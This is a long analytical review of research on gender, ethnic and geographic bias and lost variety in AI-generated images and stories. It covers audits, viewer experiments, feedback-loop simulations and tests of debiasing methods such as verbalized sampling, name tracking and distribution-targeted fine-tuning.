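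Occupations were also the most lopsided of the four kinds of prompt in the study. Most produced almost only men, including construction jobs (1% women) and installers (close to 0%). Prompts for "a person and" an object were much more balanced, most often producing around 40% women. Everyday activities fell in between, with women in 88% of images of baby care, 8% of car maintenance and 3% of mowing. Most of the other prompts have no official statistics to compare with, so the researchers could show exaggeration only for jobs. An audit limited to occupations will make a model look more one-sided than it is across ordinary requests.

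### Are newer versions fairer?

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, from September 2026, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. Each version produced 100 images per occupation, using five prompt wordings. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce. The paper reports this gap for all 20 occupations and for the ten traditionally female ones, and the gap for the ten traditionally male ones is calculated from those two figures. The last column gives the average distance from an even split.

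| Version | All 20 jobs | Traditionally female jobs | Traditionally male jobs | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −27.1 | −41.1 | −13.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | −27.6 | −39.8 | −15.4 | 31.5 |
| XL | −31.2 | −45.9 | −16.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | −20.4 | −26.0 | −14.8 | 29.1 |

The paper's title is accurate for the second and third versions but not for the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose gap is 6.7 points smaller than that of version 1.5. The abstract's wording, that newer versions are not steadily fairer, is more accurate. Four versions are also too few to establish a trend, and the newest dates from 2024.

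All of the improvement came from traditionally female jobs. In traditionally male jobs, 3 Medium matched the workforce slightly less closely than version 1.5, and 98% of the pilots it generated were men. This is why the last column shows no progress. Raising the share of women among receptionists towards the real 90% brings a model closer to the workforce but can take it further from an even split, so whether the model has improved depends on the reference distribution.

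The gaps mostly reflect a shift towards men rather than exaggerated gender differences between jobs. In the workforce, women average about 81% of the traditionally female jobs and 20% of the traditionally male ones. In images from version 1.5, the averages were about 40% and 7%, which makes the two groups of jobs look more alike than they are. The largest gap was for social workers, who are 82% women in reality and 22% in the images from version 2.1.

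#### A conflict over nurses

Some of this shift may come from DeepFace, the software that assigned the genders. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 42% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were men. Girrbach and colleagues tested the same version along with four other models, and on average about 96% of the images for nursing jobs showed women. Even if the other four models showed only women, at most about 20% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium could have shown men.

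The two audits used different prompts and settings, and the nursing category covers several roles. Their classifiers also differed greatly. The vision-language model that Girrbach and colleagues used classified 228 of 229 real photographs correctly. In the test described earlier, DeepFace recognised only 68.7% of the "happy" women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated, and far fewer of the unhappy ones.

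If DeepFace missed women in these images at the lower of those error rates, the true share of women in the ten traditionally female jobs would be about 61%, not the 42% the paper reports, and the finding that most people in images of these jobs are men would be false. A random sample of 50 images would then contain about five errors, so the two found in the manual check don't rule out this error rate. The most extreme results, such as programmers being 97% to 100% men in every version, are more reliable, because the software would have to miss nearly all the women for a balanced set to produce those figures.

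### Commercial models and other countries

The image generators that most people used in 2026 are commercial products, and there is less evidence on them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* includes 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, covering five jobs. According to the paper's table, 70% of these images showed men, compared with 84% for the four versions of Stable Diffusion. However, the researchers picked the five jobs because the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped on them, so almost any other model would probably have looked better.

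*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports one Midjourney image for each of two prompts per occupation, covering 67 occupations without specifying gender. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when it described the work instead. One image per prompt can show an overall shift towards men, but not whether repeating a prompt would produce the same person each time.

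*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. It studies attractiveness, however, and the prompts for most of its 51,300 images specified the person's sex and ethnicity or nationality, so those images can't be used to measure which gender a model generates by default. None of these studies is as large as the audit by Girrbach and colleagues, so it remains largely unknown how far the newest commercial models' images differ from the workforce.

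Whether generated images exaggerate a gender imbalance can also depend on which country's workforce they are compared with. *BAFIS* (2026) prompted image models in English and German and compared the results with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium leaned strongly towards men, but the study found no increase in bias relative to the German workforce, whereas earlier comparisons with American figures had found one. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller surplus of men than the German statistics. The comparison is approximate because the 151 occupations in the prompts don't correspond directly to the agency's categories.

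### Default places

According to *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt asks for a photo of something such as a house without naming a country, the generated images over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) measured the default indirectly. The researchers generated images with and without a country in the prompt, sorted them into clusters of similar pictures, and compared how each country's images were spread over the clusters. Across five models, the images without a country were closest to those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892. This was the highest score for any pair, narrowly ahead of China and Korea at 0.888. The result shows that adding "United States" to a prompt changes little, but not that a viewer would recognise the default images as American.

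In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), about 83% of the images generated from neutral religious prompts, such as "a place of worship", had Christian associations, although less than a third of the world's people are Christian. Prompts about life events also tended to produce Western settings. An image search engine returned a wider range of places for similar requests, so the web contains more variety than the generated images. But a search engine may deliberately vary its results, so it is a poor substitute for the training data.

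Naming a country in the prompt doesn't restore the variety. *Where Do Images Come From?* generated 250 images for each combination of an object and a country and compared them with real photographs. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, was moderate to high, but recall, the share of real images that resemble a generated one, was close to zero. The generated images were plausible but covered almost none of the variety in the real photographs, possibly because they were often close-ups, while real photographs show objects in many different surroundings. Low recall is stronger evidence of lost variety than a skewed count of countries, though neither result shows at which stage the variety was lost.

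*AI's Blind Spots* (2025) asked two models for scenes in the "USA" and in each American state and state capital. The images for "USA" resembled those for a few highly urban places and were very different from those for small capitals such as Juneau, Alaska, and Pierre, South Dakota. When the prompt named a state, the models often produced distinct and recognisable landscapes. They had therefore learned what Alaska looks like, even though their images for "USA" did not reflect it.

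That looks like mode collapse, but it could also be a faithful copy of the captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a glacier is likely to write "Alaska" rather than "USA", just as someone who posts a photograph of a female mechanic is likely to mention her gender. If so, few training images captioned "USA" would show glaciers, and a model that had learned the captions perfectly would still generate a city street for "USA". Checking this would require comparing the generated images with the training images captioned "USA", as Seshadri and colleagues did for occupations.

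## Experiments on viewers and on models trained on generated data

The audits in the previous sections count what models produce. Saying that this output reinforces stereotypes is a further claim about its effect on people who see it or on later models that learn from it. Researchers have tested the effect on people mostly by showing them images, and the effect on later models mostly in small simulations.

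### Judgements before and after seeing images

The experiments on viewers follow a design that predates generative AI. In their 2015 study of Google image search, Kay and colleagues also changed the proportion of women in search results for a profession, showed people the results, and asked them to estimate the real proportion. On average, the images determined about 7% of the estimate, and people's earlier beliefs determined the rest. Someone who thought that 30% of a profession were women would therefore move to about 31% after seeing results with 50%. People also rated search results more highly when they matched the stereotype for the job.

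In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a similar test with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 100 headshots of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. In each of 100 trials, 100 participants looked at six real faces, one from each of six groups, and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then saw 100 screens, each showing three of the generated headshots for 1.5 seconds. The other half saw abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each group.

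| Face chosen | Before headshots | After headshots | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| White woman | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Asian man | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Asian woman | 20.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Black woman | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

The share of White men rose by 5.8 percentage points in the first group and fell by 1.1 in the second. The difference of 7 points is a moderate effect (d = 0.46), but with only 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave the same result.

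The fractals rule out the possibility that people chose more White men simply because they were doing the task a second time. However, participants knew that they were looking at AI-generated financial managers, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected and chosen accordingly. A third group that saw headshots in realistic proportions would have helped to separate the effect of the skew from the effect of seeing financial managers at all. Participants also weren't estimating the makeup of the workforce, so the experiment shows that their judgements moved towards the images but doesn't measure how much less accurate those judgements became.

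*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered studies in which American participants looked at six generated faces and then estimated a percentage. A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any faces.

| Question | Uniform set of six images | Varied set of six images |
|---|---|---|
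| What share of chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | all White | one from each of six races |
| What share of accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | all men | three men, three women |
| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | all bearded | varying facial hair |
| What share of Middle Eastern women wear head covers? | all covered | three covered, three not |

Seeing the varied sets lowered the estimates for all four questions, compared with seeing no images. Seeing the uniform sets raised the estimates for the last three but had no significant effect on the estimated share of White workers.

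AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as less biased, but this is true only if people's original estimates were too high and their new ones were not too low. In the varied set for the first question, one in six people was White. White people are about three-quarters of employed Americans, so a viewer who took the set as representative of the workforce would greatly underestimate their share. The experiment is good evidence that images move beliefs in either direction, but weaker evidence that varied images make beliefs more accurate.

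Some of the uniform sets resemble what a user would get. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL, the model behind these sets, depicted 91% of accountants and more than 99% of tailors as men. Six generated accountants would all be men 56% of the time (0.907⁶), and six tailors 97% of the time. An all-White set is less typical for some jobs. The model depicted 61% of chefs as White, so six chefs would all be White only 5% of the time.

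#### How long the effects last

Neither study retested participants later. AlDahoul and colleagues asked their question right after the sixth image. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether their effect persists, but note that even a temporary effect could matter, given how many people see generated images.

The viewing conditions were also only partly realistic. The 1.5 seconds per screen is close to the 1.7 seconds that people spend on an average image on their phones, according to a figure Glickman and Sharot cite, but people rarely see 300 portraits of financial managers in one sitting. AlDahoul and colleagues used only six images, but participants had to write down each person's perceived race and gender, or their facial hair or head cover, before answering. This draws attention to the feature in the final question, which an illustration in a news article would not do.

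Telling people that an image came from AI may not protect them. In the four studies, labelling the images as AI-generated rather than attributing them to an artist made no significant difference. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, the AI label increased the system's influence on participants. They judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that leaned towards "sad". By the last block of trials, they chose "sad" 61% of the time, although half of the groups were happy. When they believed that the same answers came from a person, they chose "sad" 55% of the time.

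That experiment also tested the whole loop from people to a model and back to people. The first 50 participants labeled 53% of the groups sad. A classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of new groups as sad, and the people who then worked with it became more biased. When other people took the place of the classifier, the bias did not grow. Of these experiments, this one demonstrates reinforcement most completely, but it concerns facial expressions, not gender or ethnicity.

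None of these experiments used generated text, so they can't show whether reading many stories about a struggling student called Juan makes people expect less of real students with that name. A story gives more detail than a headshot, but people read most generated stories one at a time.

### How a skew can grow from one model to the next

Generated text and images could raise concerns for later models if they end up in training data. Suppose that 60% of the people in a training set are men, and that each new model slightly sharpens what it learned by raising the odds to the power of 1.2. The table compares a chain of models that learn only from their predecessor's output with a chain in which half of each training set is fresh data from people.

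| Model in the chain | Men, with only generated data | Men, with half fresh human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62% | 62% |
| 5th | 73% | 64% |
| 10th | 92% | 65% |

In the first chain, each model sharpens a distribution that the previous model already sharpened. In the second, the fresh data pull the share back towards 60% each time, and it settles near 65%.

A group can also disappear without any sharpening, in the same way that model collapse removes rare content. If one person in a thousand has a certain name, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss that name 37% of the time. Whole groups can be lost this way too, but more slowly. Even if every model copies its training set perfectly, random sampling moves a group's share up or down, with an average change of zero, and a group that reaches zero cannot return. After enough generations only one group is left. A group's chance of being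 the one left equals its original share, so a 10% minority would vanish in nine out of ten chains of models.

### Why faithful sampling limits the growth

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a skew stops growing. In their example, a model labels photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. The pictures don't show which, and two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse". Labeling every woman a nurse is again the most accurate strategy, but when those labels become training data, the share of "nurse" labels rises. If the model instead assigns labels at random in the original proportions, the share stays the same.

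Their general result uses three numbers. In every round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which a model's share can differ from the share in its own training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's total distance from the truth never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) / m

A simplified case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose the training data have settled at a distance e from the truth and the model adds the full δ, so its labels are off by e + δ. A fraction k/(m + k) of the data comes from the model and the rest is accurate, so e = (e + δ) × k/(m + k). Solving this gives e = δk/m, so the model's own distance from the truth is e + δ = δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do.

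Taori and Hashimoto then ran the process on real classifiers, keeping all earlier data and adding new labels from both people and the model in each round. In the first test, half of the pictures showed dogs. The classifier reproduced that share well. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%.

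The second test used photographs of people doing everyday activities, such as cooking. The researchers tracked activities in which 60–80% of the labels were female (70% overall). The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the new labels came from the model and 95% when half did. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male, so the models were exaggerating stereotypes rather than shifting towards one gender.

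The first model accounted for 20 points of the total increase of 25 to 27 points, before any feedback took place. More human labels made little difference to the final result because, with a δ of 20 points, even the milder limit is 40 points, more than the 30 points available. A better-calibrated first model would have helped much more.

Glickman and Sharot's classifier shows why δ can be so large. When they trained it on mostly accurate labels with a tilt of three percentage points towards "sad", its answers had the same tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same small tilt, it called every group sad. The less information a picture gives about the right answer, the more a model gains by always giving the more common one. A request for "a software developer" doesn't specify the person's gender, so a model trained to give one best answer similarly gains by always choosing the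 more common gender.

For text, Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of getting output from GPT-2: drawing words at random from the likelier options, and beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, which they used as a rough sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random draws and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. However, random draws don't guarantee a small δ for today's assistants. Post-training can concentrate a model's probabilities so strongly that a random draw nearly always gives the same name, which then enters the next training set nearly as often as if the most probable name were always used.

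### Repeated training on faces and biographies

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) used generated images of people, whereas Taori and Hashimoto's image models could only mislabel photographs of real people. Each image generator learned from its predecessor's images, and each new classifier learned from the new images with labels from the previous classifier. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. The chains of generators converged on the majority, and the researchers found that groups could become unequally represented even when the original dataset was balanced.

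Wyllie and colleagues used software to assign each generated face to a group. As image quality falls over the generations, some minority faces may become unrecognisable before the generator stops producing them, as may have happened with DCGAN's professors. Either way, a later classifier no longer gets usable examples of the group. The study also found that unfairness can grow when the images stay fixed and only the labels pass from one model to the next.

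In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies that it generated. Each round used only the latest generated set. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of an average text was still human-written. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples.

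The researchers measured bias on real biographies, using a gap score that summarises how much the model's success at identifying the right profession differs between men and women. They also gave the model MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
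| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities suffer. The first round supports this in both versions, but the evidence from later rounds is mixed. In the seeded version, the gaps were largest after the MMLU score had already fallen by eight points or more, and the few-shot gap ended close to where it began. By the end, the model scored around chance on MMLU and had become worse at identifying professions in general, so the smaller gap is hardly an improvement.

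The first round of generated data raised the gap by 2.7 points in the seeded version, but the earlier training on real biographies had raised it by almost 2.9, from 10.3. The score also jumped by 4.5 points between two seeded rounds, so small changes could be noise. The better evidence comes from a variant that limited the general decline by restarting from the same earlier model in every round. After five rounds, its gap was 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while its MMLU scores were still 39.1 and 37.3.

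The paper also reports that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved throughout. Because the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, the improvement mainly shows that the generated biographies became easier to predict, not that the model got better.

### Whether keeping real data protects small groups

Most of these simulations replace the training data in each round. Critics of the more alarming predictions reply that real datasets accumulate: new generated material joins the older human material, which doesn't disappear. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the theory for a simple model that learns a bell curve from n examples per round. With replacement, the curve's variance shrinks to zero. With accumulation, it settles on average at this fraction of the original:

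sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 200 examples per round, the curve keeps 99% of its variance, so accumulation almost entirely solves the problem. With 10 examples, it keeps 84%. A bell curve has no separate groups, but the formula suggests why an average can hide a loss within a small group. If a dataset gains 200 people per round and only 10 belong to a minority, variety within that minority may shrink much more than variety overall.

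The result also assumes that each model reproduces its training data without a consistent bias. Taori and Hashimoto's more detailed bound covers the case where it doesn't. Suppose every model adds the full δ, no new human data arrive, and each round generates a batch as large as the original dataset. After nine rounds, the skew can reach 10δ with replacement but only 2.9δ with accumulation. After 99 rounds, it can reach 100δ with replacement and 5.2δ with accumulation. Keeping old human data therefore greatly slows the skew's growth but doesn't limit it. A limit requires new human data in every round, and as the photographs of activities showed, even that limit is useless when δ is large.

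Developers don't train on everything a model produces, and the way they select examples can also reduce variety. Qiao and colleagues studied filters that keep the generated examples closest to some reference. Filtering is a common remedy for model collapse, but the reference may be narrow, as when a hospital has only its own patients to compare with. The researchers proved that if the filter always favours the same narrow target, variety falls towards zero even when all earlier data stay in the pool. In their simulation with 200 examples per round, variety fell quickly at first and then more slowly.

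Keeping the original data can't prevent this because its share of the dataset shrinks as generated data is added. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the original dataset, and each round adds a generated batch of the same size as the original, from which the filter has removed that minority. After nine rounds, all the real records remain, but the minority's share has fallen to 1%. Qiao and colleagues found that combining references from several institutions reduced the loss of variety.

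People also filter a model's output when they choose what to publish. Kay and colleagues' participants preferred search results that fitted the stereotype, and Maluleke and colleagues' annotators tended to judge White faces more realistic. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports that people made fewer biased choices when there was less stereotyped AI content to choose from, but that awareness of the problem didn't stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. If users discard the less stereotypical images, the images that reach the web are more skewed than the model's full output.

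### Evidence from deployed models

All the training results above come from simulations or small models. They show that the loop can happen, but not that it has changed the people a commercial model generates.

Parts of the loop exist outside the laboratory. Generated names already appear as invented authors in online repositories. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations because they were worried about training on their own output. Some developers, including OLMo 3's, have also deliberately trained on other models' text. None of this shows that a demographic skew has grown as a result.

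Deployed models can pick up stereotypes from the web even if no AI generated the content there. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes a study of almost 1.4 million online images and videos, which tended to show women as younger than men in the same job. The US census shows no such difference for the high-status jobs in question. When the researchers had ChatGPT write and rate about 35,000 résumés, it made women slightly younger and less experienced, and it rated older men as better candidates. These results match the stereotype in the images.

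Successive commercial models also don't show the steady growth that the simulations produce. The name Elena Vasquez became less common in later versions of Claude, and the newest Stable Diffusion model in *Newer Is Not Fairer* matched the workforce better than its predecessors. Developers change their data and training methods between versions, which could hide or outweigh a feedback effect. To detect one, researchers would have to train one model on a collection of web pages and another on the same collection with the generated pages removed, then compare the people in the two models' outputs.

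## Tests of methods that widen the output

Researchers have tried to widen the output by rewording prompts, tracking what a model has already produced, retraining it, and choosing each person's attributes before the model starts writing. Most of the tests measure only variety, so they can show that a model repeats itself less but not which groups appear more or less often as a result.

### Asking for several answers at once

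In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, for example five US states rather than one. Software can then draw one at random according to those probabilities. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internal scores. It relies on models being better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* notes that its successful prompts for probabilities have the same structure as verbalized sampling.

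According to *Verbalized Sampling*, typicality bias pushes a model towards the most typical response to any prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one particular joke, but a request for five jokes with their probabilities typically gets a varied set. In creative writing, this second kind of request produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more.

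These gains may not fully carry over to separate users. The paper compared methods at the same total number of responses and counted every item on each list, so 30 responses would come from six lists of five. Items on one list differ partly because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. If a million people each drew one answer from the same list of five, any two of them would have at least a 20% chance of getting the same answer.

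The stated probabilities can also be far from any obvious reference. In the paper's example for US states, the model gave Alaska a probability of 17%, compared with 2% if all 50 states were equally likely.

Longer texts can still resemble each other in other ways. In *Synonymix* (2026), which simulates groups of people, a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor kept appearing in the life stories of different personas. Verbalized sampling did not remove similar stylistic patterns.

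These results cover variety and quality, not gender or ethnicity. A model that invents five software developers in a single list might include about as many women as men, which would put women far above their 20% share of the real workforce.

### Asking an image model for diversity

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, measured demographic shares in the output of five image models for five occupations: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. For each model and occupation, they generated ten images with a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with an added instruction to show diversity. At least two people labelled the gender and race in each image. The table gives averages across the five occupations, calculated from the published results.

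| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White people, neutral prompt | White people, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |

The instruction made FLUX's images more racially mixed, though not in every occupation. It barely changed most of DALL·E 3's results, except for CEOs, who went from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 40% White and 20% Black. The other three models overcorrected. For example, Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women.

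With the instruction, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from generating only White nurses to only Black nurses, and from only White teachers to only Asian teachers. The output was just as concentrated as before, but in a different group. An audit that checked only whether the share of White people fell would have counted this as a success.

The samples are very small. Even if all ten images show women, the true share could be as low as about 69%, and some results rest on fewer images. For example, the 29% women reported among DALL·E 3's nurses can't come from ten images, but it fits two out of seven. A change from ten men to ten women is still far too large to be chance.

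Dividing the images among groups in advance is more reliable. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, had software choose a target distribution, write a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and generate the matching number of images. They tested this on 30 occupations, with 50 images per occupation before and after, and used software to sort skin tones into six types. With an equal-shares target, the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30% of the images of people in high-status jobs, compared with the 33% they would have in an even spread across the six types.

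Nizam and Davis also tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed demographic terms to the prompt. With EntiGen, 77% to 93% of the people generated had one of the two darkest skin types, depending on the status of the job. They attribute this to captions rarely mentioning light skin when it is the default, so that asking for light skin has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a large one. This resembles the pattern in captions for female mechanics. But it can't be the whole explanation, because their own method also uses demographic descriptions and came much closer to an even spread. They did not check whether the added words also changed people's clothes or surroundings.

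### Tracking names across many stories

A prompt affects one request at a time, so a model can reuse a name from one story in the next. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested ways to control repetition across a whole collection. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, each based on five pictograms, and compared ordinary prompting with seven other strategies, four of which appear in the table. A "new" name is one that made up less than 2% of the model's ordinary output.

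| Strategy | Chance that two characters share a name | Part due to new names | Real first names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 1.6% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews the names | 1.0% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Five candidate sets, no tracking | 0.8% | at most 0.8% | 43% |
| Five candidate sets, strict tracking | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

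Banning the names a model overuses leads it to overuse others. After the ban, Gemma 3 27B used the name Hemlock 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The displacement was only partial, since on average repetition of the old names fell by 6.8 percentage points while repetition of new ones rose by 1.1.

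The larger drawback may be a loss of realism. When familiar names were forbidden, the models often invented names, and the share of names found in official registers of first names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began naming them and repeatedly used Zorvath (78 times) and Zephyrine (73 times). A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect on repetition.

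The strategy that worked best, which the researchers call speculative naming, separates the choice of names from the writing:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders where the names should be.
2. It drafts five sets of names for the characters and states a probability for each set.
3. Software gives each name a score, which is its share of characters in the model's ordinary output or in the stories written so far, whichever is higher.
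4. The software selects the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If there is no such set, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. It puts the selected names into the story and adds them to the running count.

A milder version makes common names less likely without ruling them out. It multiplies each set's stated probability by exp(−λs), where s is the set's total score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives one set a probability of 80% and another 20%. The first set scores 0.2 because one of its names already belongs to 20% of characters, and the second scores 0 because its names are unused. With λ at 10, the first set's weight falls to 0.8 × e⁻² ≈ 0.11, while the second's stays at 0.2. The software would then choose the first set about 35% of the time.

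Drawing from the five candidate sets without a penalty cut repetition by 89%, and strict tracking raised the reduction to 95%. Placeholders alone did much less. When models filled them in themselves, Elara remained the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Tracking mattered most for persistent defaults. Without it, Elara stayed the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of characters, but the name soon lost that position with tracking.

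Counting full names somewhat overstates the improvement, because about 40% of the names from speculative naming had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories. By first name alone, the chance of a match under strict tracking was 1.0%. The chance for ordinary stories was 7.3% by full name and must be at least as high by first name, so the reduction is still at least 86%.

The method also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary prompting. In a blind comparison, three readers, including the study's first author, reached a majority on eight pairs. They judged the method's names more natural than the ordinary ones in six of them, but eight pairs are too few to establish a preference.

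The study did not measure the characters' gender or ethnicity. A limit on each name could have demographic effects opposite to those of sharpening. If a minority has only five common first names and each is limited to about 2% of characters, the group can't make up much more than 10% of characters. The limit would barely affect a group with hundreds of names.

### Training a model to prefer rare answers

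Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed, changes which answers a model learns from. Ordinary preference training contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In this method, the model writes many answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them. The model then trains to prefer the rarest answer in the group near the top score over the most common answer in the group near the bottom. A setting controls how wide the two groups are. At zero, the method is the same as ordinary preference training, and higher values trade some quality for more variety.

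The main test used the random personas described earlier, each with a first name (often Astrid), a city of birth and an occupation. Every correctly formatted persona had the same score, so both groups contained all of them. In one version, the software picked one of the three attributes at random and preferred a persona with a rare value for it to one with a common value. The researchers then generated 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted personas.

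| Model | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| After ordinary preference training | 12% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| After diverse preference training | 52% | 45% | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 3% | 1% | 0.4% | 100% |

Both trained versions in the table learned from their own newly generated answers. Diversity averaged 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary training, so it was more than six times as high. The paper describes this as a 45.6% improvement, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. GPT-4o's 0.4% means that its 10,000 personas had only about 38 different occupations.

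The comparison with the original model understates the gain, because this ratio tends to fall as the sample grows and the original model produced fewer than half as many usable personas. The number of different first names rose from about 1,400 to about 5,200.

More names don't necessarily make the population more realistic. Many real people share a name, but the method rewards rarity and has no target at which to stop. The researchers also did not report the personas' gender or ethnicity, so the training could have removed the name Astrid while raising, lowering or not changing the share of women.

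*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes a training method meant to preserve variety. During the first stage of training, each document comes with a short description of its topic, events and characters. Post-training then teaches the model to write a good answer from such a description, without changing how it chooses the description. To answer a request, the model first generates a description, which still reflects the breadth of the original data, and then writes from it. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between the base model and a conventionally trained assistant. The measure included how varied the characters' names, locations and cultural settings were, but not which groups they represented.

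### Training a model towards chosen shares

Training needs a target to control which groups appear. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, trained four small open models on prompts about 39 American and British occupations. They used two targets for gender, the proportions in the real workforce and an even split.

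The method adds special tokens that stand for "male" and "female". One part of the training adjusts the probabilities of these tokens to match the target, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the token. When a user makes a request, the software draws a token at random and the model continues from it. Because the choice of gender happens in this one step, training can control it directly.

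The table gives the average gap between women's share of the output and the target for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points across the American occupations.

| Method | Target: real workforce | Target: even split |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| State the target in the prompt | 23.1 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 24.7 | 5.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 17.7 | 50.0 |
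| Special tokens | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Stating the target in the prompt made the results worse. Preference training produced complete collapse even though its examples were balanced: its gap of 50 points from an even split means that every answer for an occupation had the same gender. Ordinary fine-tuning came as close to an even split as the special tokens did. The test could hardly have shown a better result for either method, because even a perfectly balanced model would miss an even split by about four points on average in samples of 100.

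Jiang and colleagues trained this model only on British occupations and tested it on American ones. The special tokens still brought its output within 7.8 points of the workforce shares and 5.0 points of an even split, so the model had not simply memorised a share for each job.

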